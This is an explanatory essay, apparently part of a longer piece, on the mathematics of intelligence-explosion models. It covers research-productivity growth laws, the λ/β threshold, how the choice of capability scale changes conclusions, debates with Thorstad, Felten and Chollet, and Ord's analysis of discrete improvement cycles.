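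If the number of researchers stays constant, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β. Since β is above zero, the exponent is below 1, and technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to growth in the number of researchers. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. If λ/β is 0.5 and the workforce doubles every ten years, technology doubles every twenty.

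AI changes the law by making labour depend on technology. Let *A* be computational efficiency, meaning how much research work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. The total amount of AI labour is then the computing power *C* multiplied by *A*. If better algorithms halve the cost of running one AI researcher, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

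speed of improvement = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent *q* is therefore 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency supplies twice the labour, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes about 81% as long as the one before. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before.

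Computing power appears only in the factor that sets the pace. At λ = 0.6, a laboratory with ten times the chips would reach any given level in about a quarter of the time, but whether its growth accelerates would still depend on the same comparison of λ and β. This assumes a fixed stock of chips. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same model and describes this assumption as conservative, because research effort would grow faster if the number of chips also grew.

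Another of the model's assumptions, that research is purely intellectual work, favours an explosion. AI researchers also run experiments, and better algorithms may not reduce the computing power these need. If they don't, Epoch AI warns, the model overstates the argument for a singularity. For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so the exponent is 1.2. If research depends equally on AI labour and on a fixed supply of experimental computing power, labour's share of λ falls to 0.3 and the exponent drops to 0.9. Growth then no longer explodes, even though ideas are no harder to find.

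The model is also narrower than Good's argument, because its researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls this an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". It suggests treating the result as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### Two quantities that share the letter r

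Papers on this subject use *r* for different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, *r* is the exponent 1 + λ − β. Epoch AI, following earlier work in economics, uses *r* for the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research. The difference is easy to miss because both quantities have a threshold of 1.

The equation *q* = 1 + β(*r* − 1) relates *q* to the ratio *r*. They pass 1 together, when λ equals β, and otherwise differ unless β is 1. The table shows some combinations, again with *A* starting at 1 and *k* at 1 per year.

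| λ | β | Ratio λ/β | Exponent 1 + λ − β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Infinite after 2 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | Infinite after 3.3 years |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | Infinite after 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Polynomial, power 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Linear |

It is safest to use *r* for the ratio λ/β and *q* for the exponent in the power law. A reader who finds "*r* = 2" in a paper about returns to research and uses it as the exponent will expect the model to reach infinity after one year, when the correct answer could be two years or ten. The ratio has no upper limit, but the exponent in this model is always below 2 because λ is at most 1 and β is above zero. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 10 and the exponent is 1.9.

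The ratio of λ to β is enough to tell whether growth accelerates, and economists can estimate it from the growth rates of research effort and technology without measuring λ and β separately. Forecasting how sharply growth accelerates requires their separate values.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Under the power law, any growth faster than exponential (*q* above 1) reaches infinity in a finite time. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the doubling times add up to a finite total.

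*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that super-exponential growth always reaches infinity at a finite date under a power law, but not under every growth law. Its main counterexample is a law in which the speed of improvement is *A* × log *A*. The growth rate is then log *A*, which rises without limit as *A* grows, so growth is super-exponential. If *A* starts at 2 and time is measured in years, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, and the next three take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but the total time taken by all the doublings is infinite. *A* reaches 2^1,000, a number with 302 digits, after 6.9 years and 2^1,000,000 after 13.8 years, and it remains finite at every later date.

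A general test separates the two kinds of growth. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed of improvement at that level. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity, which in calculus means integrating 1 divided by the speed, gives the total time to reach infinity. If the total is finite, growth is singular. If the total has no limit, the quantity stays finite on every date, provided the law continues to hold. (Mathematicians know this as Osgood's test, and Roth's postscript relies on it too.)

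A small change in the growth law can determine whether a system reaches infinity in finite time. A system that grows at a rate of *A* log *A* never reaches it, but if the logarithm is squared, a system that starts at 2 gets there in about 1.4 years.

Laws in the gap aren't purely artificial. The paper describes a population of AI researchers in which each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number, because they learn a little from each other's work. The size of the population gives the factor *A*, and the shared learning gives the factor log *A*. But even slight duplication of effort, or a slight rise in difficulty, would push the law out of this narrow range. The range would matter little if equations of this type described the whole process, but the time each cycle takes makes it much wider.

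The test depends on the growth law at every level up to infinity, so measurements near one level can mislead. For example, if a system follows *A* log *A* and an observer studies it when *A* is about 22,000, a 1% rise in *A* raises the speed by 1.1%. The observer therefore fits a power law with an exponent of 1.1 and predicts that *A* will become infinite in exactly one year. In fact *A* will still be finite then, at about 640 billion. The prediction is wrong about the shape of the growth, but that error might matter little to whoever had to respond.

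A growth law that looks weak over the measured range could later strengthen and become singular, just as one that looks explosive could weaken. An exponent above 1 over some range is therefore evidence for an explosion, but confirming one requires an assumption about what happens at higher levels.

### Combining several loops

In Jones's law for AI, better technology has two effects. It makes labour more plentiful and ideas scarcer. A real laboratory has many more such effects. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find further algorithms. The models also earn money, which buys chips. Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1%. In the power law, the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to *A* is *q*.

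Their rule is to multiply elasticities along each loop and then add up the loops. In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency affects further algorithmic progress in two ways. It does so directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. It also does so through what they call the core feedback loop, in which efficiency raises AI capability and capability speeds up research. The total is:

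total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with staff and computing power held constant. Suppose, using invented values, that the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The core loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the total is 0.8 and growth slows down. If AI then becomes more useful in research and the 0.5% rises to 0.9%, the core loop contributes 0.72. The total is now 1.12 and growth accelerates, although neither loop is above 1 by itself.

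Jones's law for AI is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − β. The loop through AI labour adds λ, because 1% more efficiency gives 1% more labour, which raises research output by λ%. The sum is 1 + λ − β, as before.

Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition so that it contains the returns to research:

*r* × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

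The familiar test "*r* is greater than 1" works only if the other two elasticities multiply to 1, as they do when AI does all the research and its labour grows in step with its efficiency. While people still do much of the work, a 1% gain in capability might add only 0.5% to total research effort. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.8% to capability, *r* would have to exceed 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. The same value of *r* can therefore be too low for explosive growth today but high enough after full automation.

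Any of these elasticities can change. Suppose the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount at first, a 1% improvement in the AI-assisted process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once that process is nine times as efficient, a further 1% raises overall efficiency by only 0.1%. Even if that process needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Progress in the AI-assisted process can therefore lower the total elasticity from above 1 to below 1.

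Loops that run through money need a more general condition. Chips, data and algorithms all accumulate, and each affects how fast the others grow, so a sum over one quantity isn't enough. Cunningham and colleagues arrange the elasticities in a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the loops amplify each other when they operate together. If income turns into chips and data in equal proportion, the calculation reduces to adding up channels. Suppose the software channel contributes 0.6, a 1% gain in capability raises income by 0.5%, and 1% more training chips and 1% more data raise capability by 0.6% and 0.3%. The economic channel then contributes 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.45. The total is 1.05, so progress would accelerate, even though it would have slowed with software alone.

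Christiano had made a similar point in his reply to Roth. In a typical growth model, machines help build more machines, so output grows exponentially even if technology stands still. Any positive return to research then makes growth faster than exponential, however quickly that return diminishes. Roth's pessimistic results apply to a world with a fixed stock of machines. Christiano accepted that an explosion that depends on building more machines would probably take years, not weeks.

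### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) makes the most developed philosophical case against these growth assumptions. He disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts the assumptions about growth.

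Thorstad's central argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish near the surface are caught first, leaving deeper and warier ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers. Even a small decline in research productivity would add up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

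Jones's law already includes this effect as β, and growth can accelerate in spite of it. Thorstad is right that the difficulty compounds, but the labour compounds too. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 again, twenty doublings of efficiency, about a million-fold gain, make further progress 64 times harder. Over the same doublings, the larger AI workforce multiplies research output by 4,096, so the growth rate ends up 64 times higher than at the start. With the two values swapped, it would end up 64 times lower. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so we can't use that observation to tell which case we are in.

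Moore's law, one of Thorstad's own examples, illustrates this. By his account, hardware capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold. To keep up the pace, the industry needed about 18 times the research effort, or just over four doublings, and capacity doubled more than twenty times. That is about five doublings of capacity per doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. The number doesn't carry over to AI, because chips aren't software and the industry also needed increasingly expensive factories. But the example shows that returns, in the sense that matters for acceleration, can be high even when research productivity falls steeply.

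Thorstad argues that diminishing returns put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, and that the burden is heavy because growth has to stay fast across many orders of magnitude. He doesn't claim that they make an explosion impossible. This part of the objection is harder to answer because the calculation above assumes that λ and β stay constant throughout a million-fold improvement, and nobody has evidence about software a million times as efficient as today's.

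Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis has the same weakness. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, produces a large difference in the systems they design. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were most plentiful. The example also treats intelligence and the ability to design machines as the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and still unable to design a computer.

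Thorstad makes a related criticism of Bostrom, whose growth law divides "optimization power", the skilled effort going into improvement, by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of getting a result. In Bostrom's illustration, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, engineers could quickly simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain, and an AI trained on a small collection of texts could learn from a whole library. Thorstad finds these scenarios fairly plausible as accounts of quick early gains, but thinks they give little reason to expect the gains to continue.

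Historical evidence supports both sides. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. This is the power law with *q* = 2, so singular growth has described a real process well for a very long time. But Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is about eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades, so a singular law can hold for most of history and still fail well before the date it predicts for infinite growth.

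The remaining disagreement is partly about what *A* measures. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers improve. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The efficiency version of the growth law avoids part of this problem because it measures the research labour that AI systems supply, which requires no scale of intelligence. But more labour of the same quality isn't the same as greater intelligence, so explosive growth in labour might come with only steady growth in intelligence.

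## Checking whether the verdict depends on the scale

A growth law requires numbers for the capability measure *A*, but many abilities have no agreed scale. The same progress can then be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess is the clearest case, because players have used a precise rating system for decades.

### One chess program, three curves

In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points when they play each other, with a draw giving each half a point. A player rated 100 points higher should take 64% of the game points, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each additional 100 rating points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so doubling the odds takes about 120 rating points.

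Suppose a program starts level with some fixed opponent and its odds against that opponent double every year.

| Year | Odds | Elo lead | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 120 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 241 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 602 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,204 | 99.9% |

The odds grow exponentially, the rating grows linearly, and the share of the points levels off. You can calculate any column from another, so they all contain the same information. But someone who saw only the odds would report explosive progress, while someone who saw only the share of the points would think progress had nearly stopped by year 5.

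*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains the mismatch. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Papers that contrast linear progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere may therefore only be comparing a logarithmic measure with a non-logarithmic one.

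### The argument from linear progress

In one of his 2018 posts for Princeton CITP, Felten used chess as evidence against an explosion. Computing power and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially since the 1980s, but the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites a similar result from Thompson and colleagues in 2022, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains in performance.

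Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence made it only linearly better as a designer. The speed of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time *T* would grow like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear. For example, if intelligence starts at 2 and its speed of improvement equals its natural logarithm, it reaches about 7,800 after 1,000 units of time and about 15.5 million after a million. Waiting a thousand times as long multiplies intelligence by about 2,000, compared with 1,000 under linear growth. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works like this, though he didn't claim to know.

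Some readers objected that linear gains in Elo are really exponential gains in quality. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the mathematics and defined "ExpElo", the exponential of Elo, which predicts the same results but would have grown exponentially over the same decades. He pointed out that any improving quantity can be rescaled this way, so the choice should depend on which measure is most natural. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and because the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

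Convention is a weak reason here. Chess officials needed a scale for sorting players, but Felten's argument needs one that shows how fast a machine of a given ability would improve other machines. His own figures can give different answers:

- Ratings rose by about 50 points a year, which multiplies strength by about 1.33.
- He put the growth of computing power at 60% a year. If algorithms improved equally fast, the combined inputs grew about 2.6-fold a year, and chess strength rose with roughly the 0.3 power of the inputs.
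- If research speed depends on intelligence in the way that chess strength depends on its inputs, the growth exponent *q* is 0.3, and intelligence grows with about the 1.4th power of time. This is faster than *T* log *T* but nowhere near an explosion.
- If research speed instead rises with the fourth power of that strength, *q* is about 1.2 and growth is singular.

Chess gives no reason to prefer one of these links to another. Felten's example shows that exponential inputs don't have to bring exponential results on every scale, but we can't infer from it how machine design behaves.

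One commenter, Sami Liedes, argued that we can only rank players from worse to better, which makes every numerical scale arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. But error rates have the same problem. If a system's error rate falls from 16% to 8%, 4% and 2% in successive years, its accuracy rises by less each year, from 84% to 92%, 96% and 98%, while the average number of images per mistake doubles each year, from about 6 to 50.

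Felten's next post, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, considers what the answers are worth. Suppose a correct answer is worth a dollar, a wrong one is worth nothing, and people make mistakes 4% of the time. A person then earns 96 cents per image. The AI system in the example matches that when its error rate reaches 4%, earns 98 cents a year later and 99 cents the year after, and can never earn more than a dollar. Over a long period, its earnings look like a single step up, with little change before or after. Value is a better guide to consequences than accuracy, but a reader of the post noted that a sudden step across most kinds of work might itself change human life forever.

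### Chollet on the progress of science

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet similarly argued that science as a whole advances linearly although its resources grow exponentially. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, and computers became about a million times faster after 1960. Yet he judged that physics made no more progress between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He rejected patent counts as evidence of exponential progress because they measure how many people work in a field.

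Chollet offered a simulation to explain this. A field contains 100 discoveries, each with a random impact and each requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with the same amount of effort to spend, and each picks the set of discoveries with the greatest total impact that this effort allows. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He then modelled a self-improving AI whose discoveries lose value exponentially. As its accumulated knowledge approaches a limit, its research stops speeding up, but each discovery is still worth less than the last, so progress falls towards zero. With exponentially growing resources, it could sustain linear progress.

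The model largely assumes its conclusion, because a finite pool of discoveries must eventually run out. Chollet acknowledged that an infinite pool would behave differently. His figures also don't fit an exponential decline well, since impact falls by 61% from the first researcher to the second but by only 21% from the second to the third. He had no data, and told readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog.

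His historical claim also depends on the scale. Suppose the range of phenomena that physicists could predict had tripled in each of the two half-centuries. A historian might well call the two periods equally important, even though the range had grown exponentially. People may judge importance by ratios, as on a logarithmic scale.

Chollet repeated the claim in a 2017 essay and added that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky answered that a glance at world GDP refutes this. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble. World output can grow exponentially while scientific progress looks linear, because output is measured in money and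 scientific progress is measured by judging its importance.

### What survives a change of scale

Taking the logarithm of a measure changes most of the shapes of growth, as the table shows for four of the earlier examples.

| Shape | Formula | Base-2 logarithm | Shape of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + *t* | log₂(1 + *t*) | Slower than linear |
| Exponential | 2^*t* | *t* | Linear |
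| Super-exponential, not singular | 2^(*t*²/10) | *t*²/10 | Quadratic |
| Singular | 10/(10 − *t*) | log₂(10/(10 − *t*)) | Singular |

Singular growth is the only kind that stays the same kind when the scale changes. If a quantity passes every finite level before year 10, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If growth is singular on one measure, it is also singular on any similar measure, and it would reach infinity on the same date.

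Unlike singular growth, which holds for every similar measure, super-exponential growth can depend on the scale. In the third row, the growth rate of the original quantity keeps rising while the growth rate of its logarithm keeps falling. So a process can pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration on one scale and fail it on another. Anyone who claims super-exponential growth therefore has to name the scale.

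Raising a measure to a power changes the result less than taking its logarithm. If one researcher uses *A* and another uses *A*², the second will find a growth exponent half as far from 1. An exponent of 1.5 becomes 1.25, and 0.5 becomes 0.75, so they still agree on whether growth is faster than exponential. This holds only if they use the new scale for both the level and its speed of growth. Felten's example gave different verdicts because it varied the link between a machine's ability and its research speed, which is a fact about the world, not a choice of units.

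A singular quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same time, but knowing this is of little help to someone watching the process unfold. About nine hours before the end of year 10, the singular quantity in the table has reached 10,000, while its base-2 logarithm is only 13.3. Each halving of the remaining time adds just one to the logarithm, so an observer who plotted the logarithm would see little cause for alarm until very late.

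The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a widely used measure of general AI ability, has the same ambiguity as Elo. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each AI model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistical method, which assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. An AI model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The paper uses a single scale and this simple form mainly to see whether the simplest approach would be informative, so the size of a point reflects a modelling choice.

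Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. Exponential growth in compute therefore brings linear growth in the index, as in Felten's chess graph. But they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, and on that scale ten times the compute makes a model about three million times as capable. Returns to compute can therefore look steeply diminishing or enormously increasing, depending on which scale is used.

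### Infinities that do no harm

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls a measure of AI ability "meek" if even exponential differences in spending on compute eventually stop affecting it. Benchmark scores are meek because they can't exceed 100%, but measures that follow a power law in compute, such as game performance and METR's time horizon, are not. Many measures of one kind have a closely related alternative of the other kind, so two slightly different measures of the same capability can imply very different returns to further investment.

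Measures in such a pair aren't similar in Ord's sense, so one can go to infinity while nothing unusual happens to the other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose a system gets 10% of its tasks wrong and its error rate falls by one percentage point a year. At first it completes an average of 10 tasks per failure. That average rises to 20 after five years, 100 after nine, and 1,000 about eleven months later, then becomes infinite at year 10. Its values are ten times those of the singular curve in the table. Over the same ten years, accuracy rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%, and the infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes.

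Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it comes from how they describe a system. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the black hole's centre, which remains in any coordinates.

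METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. As a simple model, suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, measured in human working time. It would complete a 69-hour task half the time, so its 50% time horizon would be 69 hours. At a 0.1% chance, the horizon would be about 693 hours, and a further drop of just 0.1 percentage points, to zero, would make it infinite.

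A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of routine professional computer work that METR tests. Ord notes that it might still be poor at learning on the job or at creative work, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. He also doubts that longer horizons would rapidly shorten improvement cycles, because the horizon measures a duration, not a speed. So even a time horizon that grew faster than exponentially would be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Such growth could still matter a great deal to the economy, because software that never failed at long computer tasks could replace a lot of human work.

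### Research skill and useful skill

Choosing a scale for intelligence first requires deciding what to measure. Benchmarks measure what a system can do, but Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. On his view, a system that needs less data or compute to learn a skill is more intelligent, so a model could lead every benchmark because it was trained on so much and still not be the most intelligent.

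Growth models in which *A* stands for computational efficiency avoid this dispute. Unlimited efficiency would give a system the equivalent of unlimited compute. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, this would solve many problems but probably wouldn't make current kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and performance may level off on tasks without such a check. Efficiency could then reach a singularity while the system remained worse than people at some intellectual work.

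A similar gap can arise between the narrow and broad capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. The condition for accelerating efficiency includes only the narrow ones. The benefit to broad capabilities depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and on whether that share changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loop's total elasticity is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates, but that each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities to efficiency by about 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues call this change in the response a "superelasticity". Here it is about −0.3, and adding it to the total gives 0.9, which is below 1. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate is about 1.6 times what it was, but broad capabilities respond only half as strongly, so their growth rate has fallen by about a fifth.

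Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably include mathematics and software as well as AI research, because results in these fields are easy to verify. They also describe how a narrow system aimed only at raising its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data, which could quickly improve broader skills. Broad capabilities could therefore catch up even after a slowdown.

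The strength of the feedback doesn't depend on the scale used for capability, because capability is an intermediate step between efficiency and research effort, and its units cancel. On the exponential-of-ECI scale, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. If each 1% rise in capability added 0.1% to research effort (an invented figure), the efficiency gain would add about 0.65%. On the square root of that scale, capability would rise by only about 3.25%, but each 1% rise would add 0.2% to research effort, so the total would still be about 0.65%.

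The choice of scale matters when the question is whether capability itself accelerates. The ECI has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so on the exponential scale each 1% gain in efficiency keeps raising capability by about the same percentage, and capability accelerates when efficiency does. On the raw index, each 1% gain adds about the same number of points, so the percentage gain shrinks as the index rises.

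### A checklist for choosing a measure

- Start from the claim. A claim about research needs a measure of research output, and a claim about economic upheaval needs money, hours of work or something else that people value. A common error is to prove one and announce the other.
- Check that zero means "none". A quantity that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 grows by 10% each time. Subtract 90 from each number and it goes from 10 to 20 to 31, so its growth rate falls from 100% to 55%. Compute and money have a true zero, but Elo and the ECI don't, so a "10% gain" on either of them means nothing.
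- Plot the data again as logarithms and as exponentials. If growth looks like a runaway process on only one of the three graphs, the claim has to include the scale.
- Look for a maximum. Scores flatten as they approach 100% even if the systems keep improving, so a flat curve near the top isn't evidence of a slowdown. Chess has a ceiling of its own, because nobody can play better than perfectly. CITP cited an estimate that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3,600, and the ceiling exists in both Elo and ExpElo.
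- Describe in words what an infinite value would mean. If the answer is "no more mistakes on this test", a singular curve is no cause for alarm by itself.
- To measure feedback, find out how much faster research goes when algorithms become more efficient. This avoids having to choose a scale for capability.
- Repeat the estimate on different tasks. Jafari and colleagues fix one scale and a public testing procedure in advance, then compare the strength of feedback on two benchmark families that have no tests in common. Agreement makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one set of tests, though both sets may still leave out the same abilities.
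- Choose the measure before looking at the trend. With enough benchmarks, scales and starting dates to pick from, almost anyone can find a straight line or an explosion.

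## Accounting for the time each cycle takes

Under the smooth growth laws in the earlier sections, every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. But a new AI system can't help with research until people have trained, tested and deployed it, which can take months. When growth is faster than exponential, this delay can change the shape of the growth curve as well as its pace, whereas in Fermi's pile the time taken by each generation changed only the pace.

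Compound interest shows why. A bank that pays 100% a year turns $1 into $2 in the first year if it credits interest annually and into $2.72 if it does so continuously, but growth is exponential either way. The savings account whose rate rises with its balance, however, passes every finite sum before year 100 only because the bank compounds continuously. If the bank credited interest once a year, the balance would be about $30,000 at year 100 and would pass $10 billion within another eight years, but it would still be finite on every later date.

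Smooth equations work well when the steps are very short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from the speaker it feeds. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the speaker to the microphone, and listeners often don't notice the steps. But steps in AI research can last months or years.

### Steps instead of a curve

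Ord models self-improvement as a series of cycles, each described by the system's capability when the cycle ends and the cycle's length, called the generation time. Capability stays constant during a cycle and jumps at the end, so its graph looks like a staircase.

Suppose a system starts at 2 and squares its capability every six months.

| Years elapsed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
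| Capability | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 |

After five years, capability is a number with 309 digits. But it never becomes infinite, because the system completes only finitely many cycles before any given date and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true of any system whose cycles have a minimum length, however much each one adds.

The same rule gives a very different result if growth is treated as continuous. The system gains *A*² − *A* in each half-year. If it gained continuously at that rate, *A* would become infinite after about four months, before the first real cycle had finished, because each small gain would immediately speed up further growth. In the real system, gains take effect only at the end of a cycle.

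### The singularity theorem

Cycles can also get shorter. Ord proves that growth in this model is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up without bound.

If the generation times have no finite total, the system completes only finitely many cycles before any given date, so its capability is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, its capability can never exceed the starting level plus that total. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, the system completes infinitely many cycles by a fixed date, and its capability passes every finite level before then.

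Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time. Larger gains can't make up for failing it, but a system that meets it can reach infinity even if it adds the same amount in every cycle.

The best-known example comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and reasoned that it would halve every two once there was as much artificial research labour as human labour. In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the work, and each doubling of computing speed makes the digital researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

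The twentieth cycle in that series would last two minutes, far too short to design and manufacture a new generation of chips. Solomonoff himself used smooth equations, in which a steady budget buys ever cheaper machines. He found an infinity at any level of spending, after about 4.6 years at his highest level, 11 years at a tenth of that, and 21.5 years at a hundredth. He cautioned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he expected the artificial research community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

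Not every shrinking series has a finite total. Suppose the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years, so the cycles take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. These lengths shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite. The table compares this series with four others.

| Length of the *n*th cycle, in years | Time for 10 cycles | Time for 1,000 | Time for 1 million | Time for infinitely many |
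|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 500 | 500,000 | no limit |
| 1/*n* | 2.93 | 7.49 | 14.39 | no limit |
| 1/*n*^1.01 | 2.90 | 7.25 | 13.48 | 100.6 |
| 1/*n*² | 1.55 | 1.644 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 3.996 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 4 |

After a million cycles, the 1/*n* system and the 1/*n*^1.01 system are less than a year apart. If its gains are unbounded, the 1/*n*^1.01 system will reach infinity just after year 100, while the 1/*n* system never will. No measurement of real cycle times could be precise enough to tell them apart.

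Ord uses a similar pair of systems to show how sharp the threshold is. In the first, cycle *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies the system's current capability *A* by 2^*A*. In the second, cycle *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Only the second is singular. But if both start at a capability of 1, the first reaches a 620-digit capability soon after year 2, while the second is still below 16 after a million cycles. The singular system would therefore be preferable to live with for at least the first few decades.

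Solomonoff's cycles halve each time, but they could shrink more slowly and still take a finite total time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential, but if it rises with the square of knowledge, growth is singular. To his surprise, the threshold lay somewhere between the two. In terms of cycles, machines that are *n* times as fast in the *n*th generation give the 1/*n* series, which has no finite total, while machines that are *n*² times as fast give the 1/*n*² series, so the cycles end before month 20. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec narrowed the gap using layers of logarithms, as in the *A* log *A* law. A speed-up of *n* × log *n* is still too slow, but *n* × (log *n*)² is fast enough.

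### Generation time and doubling time

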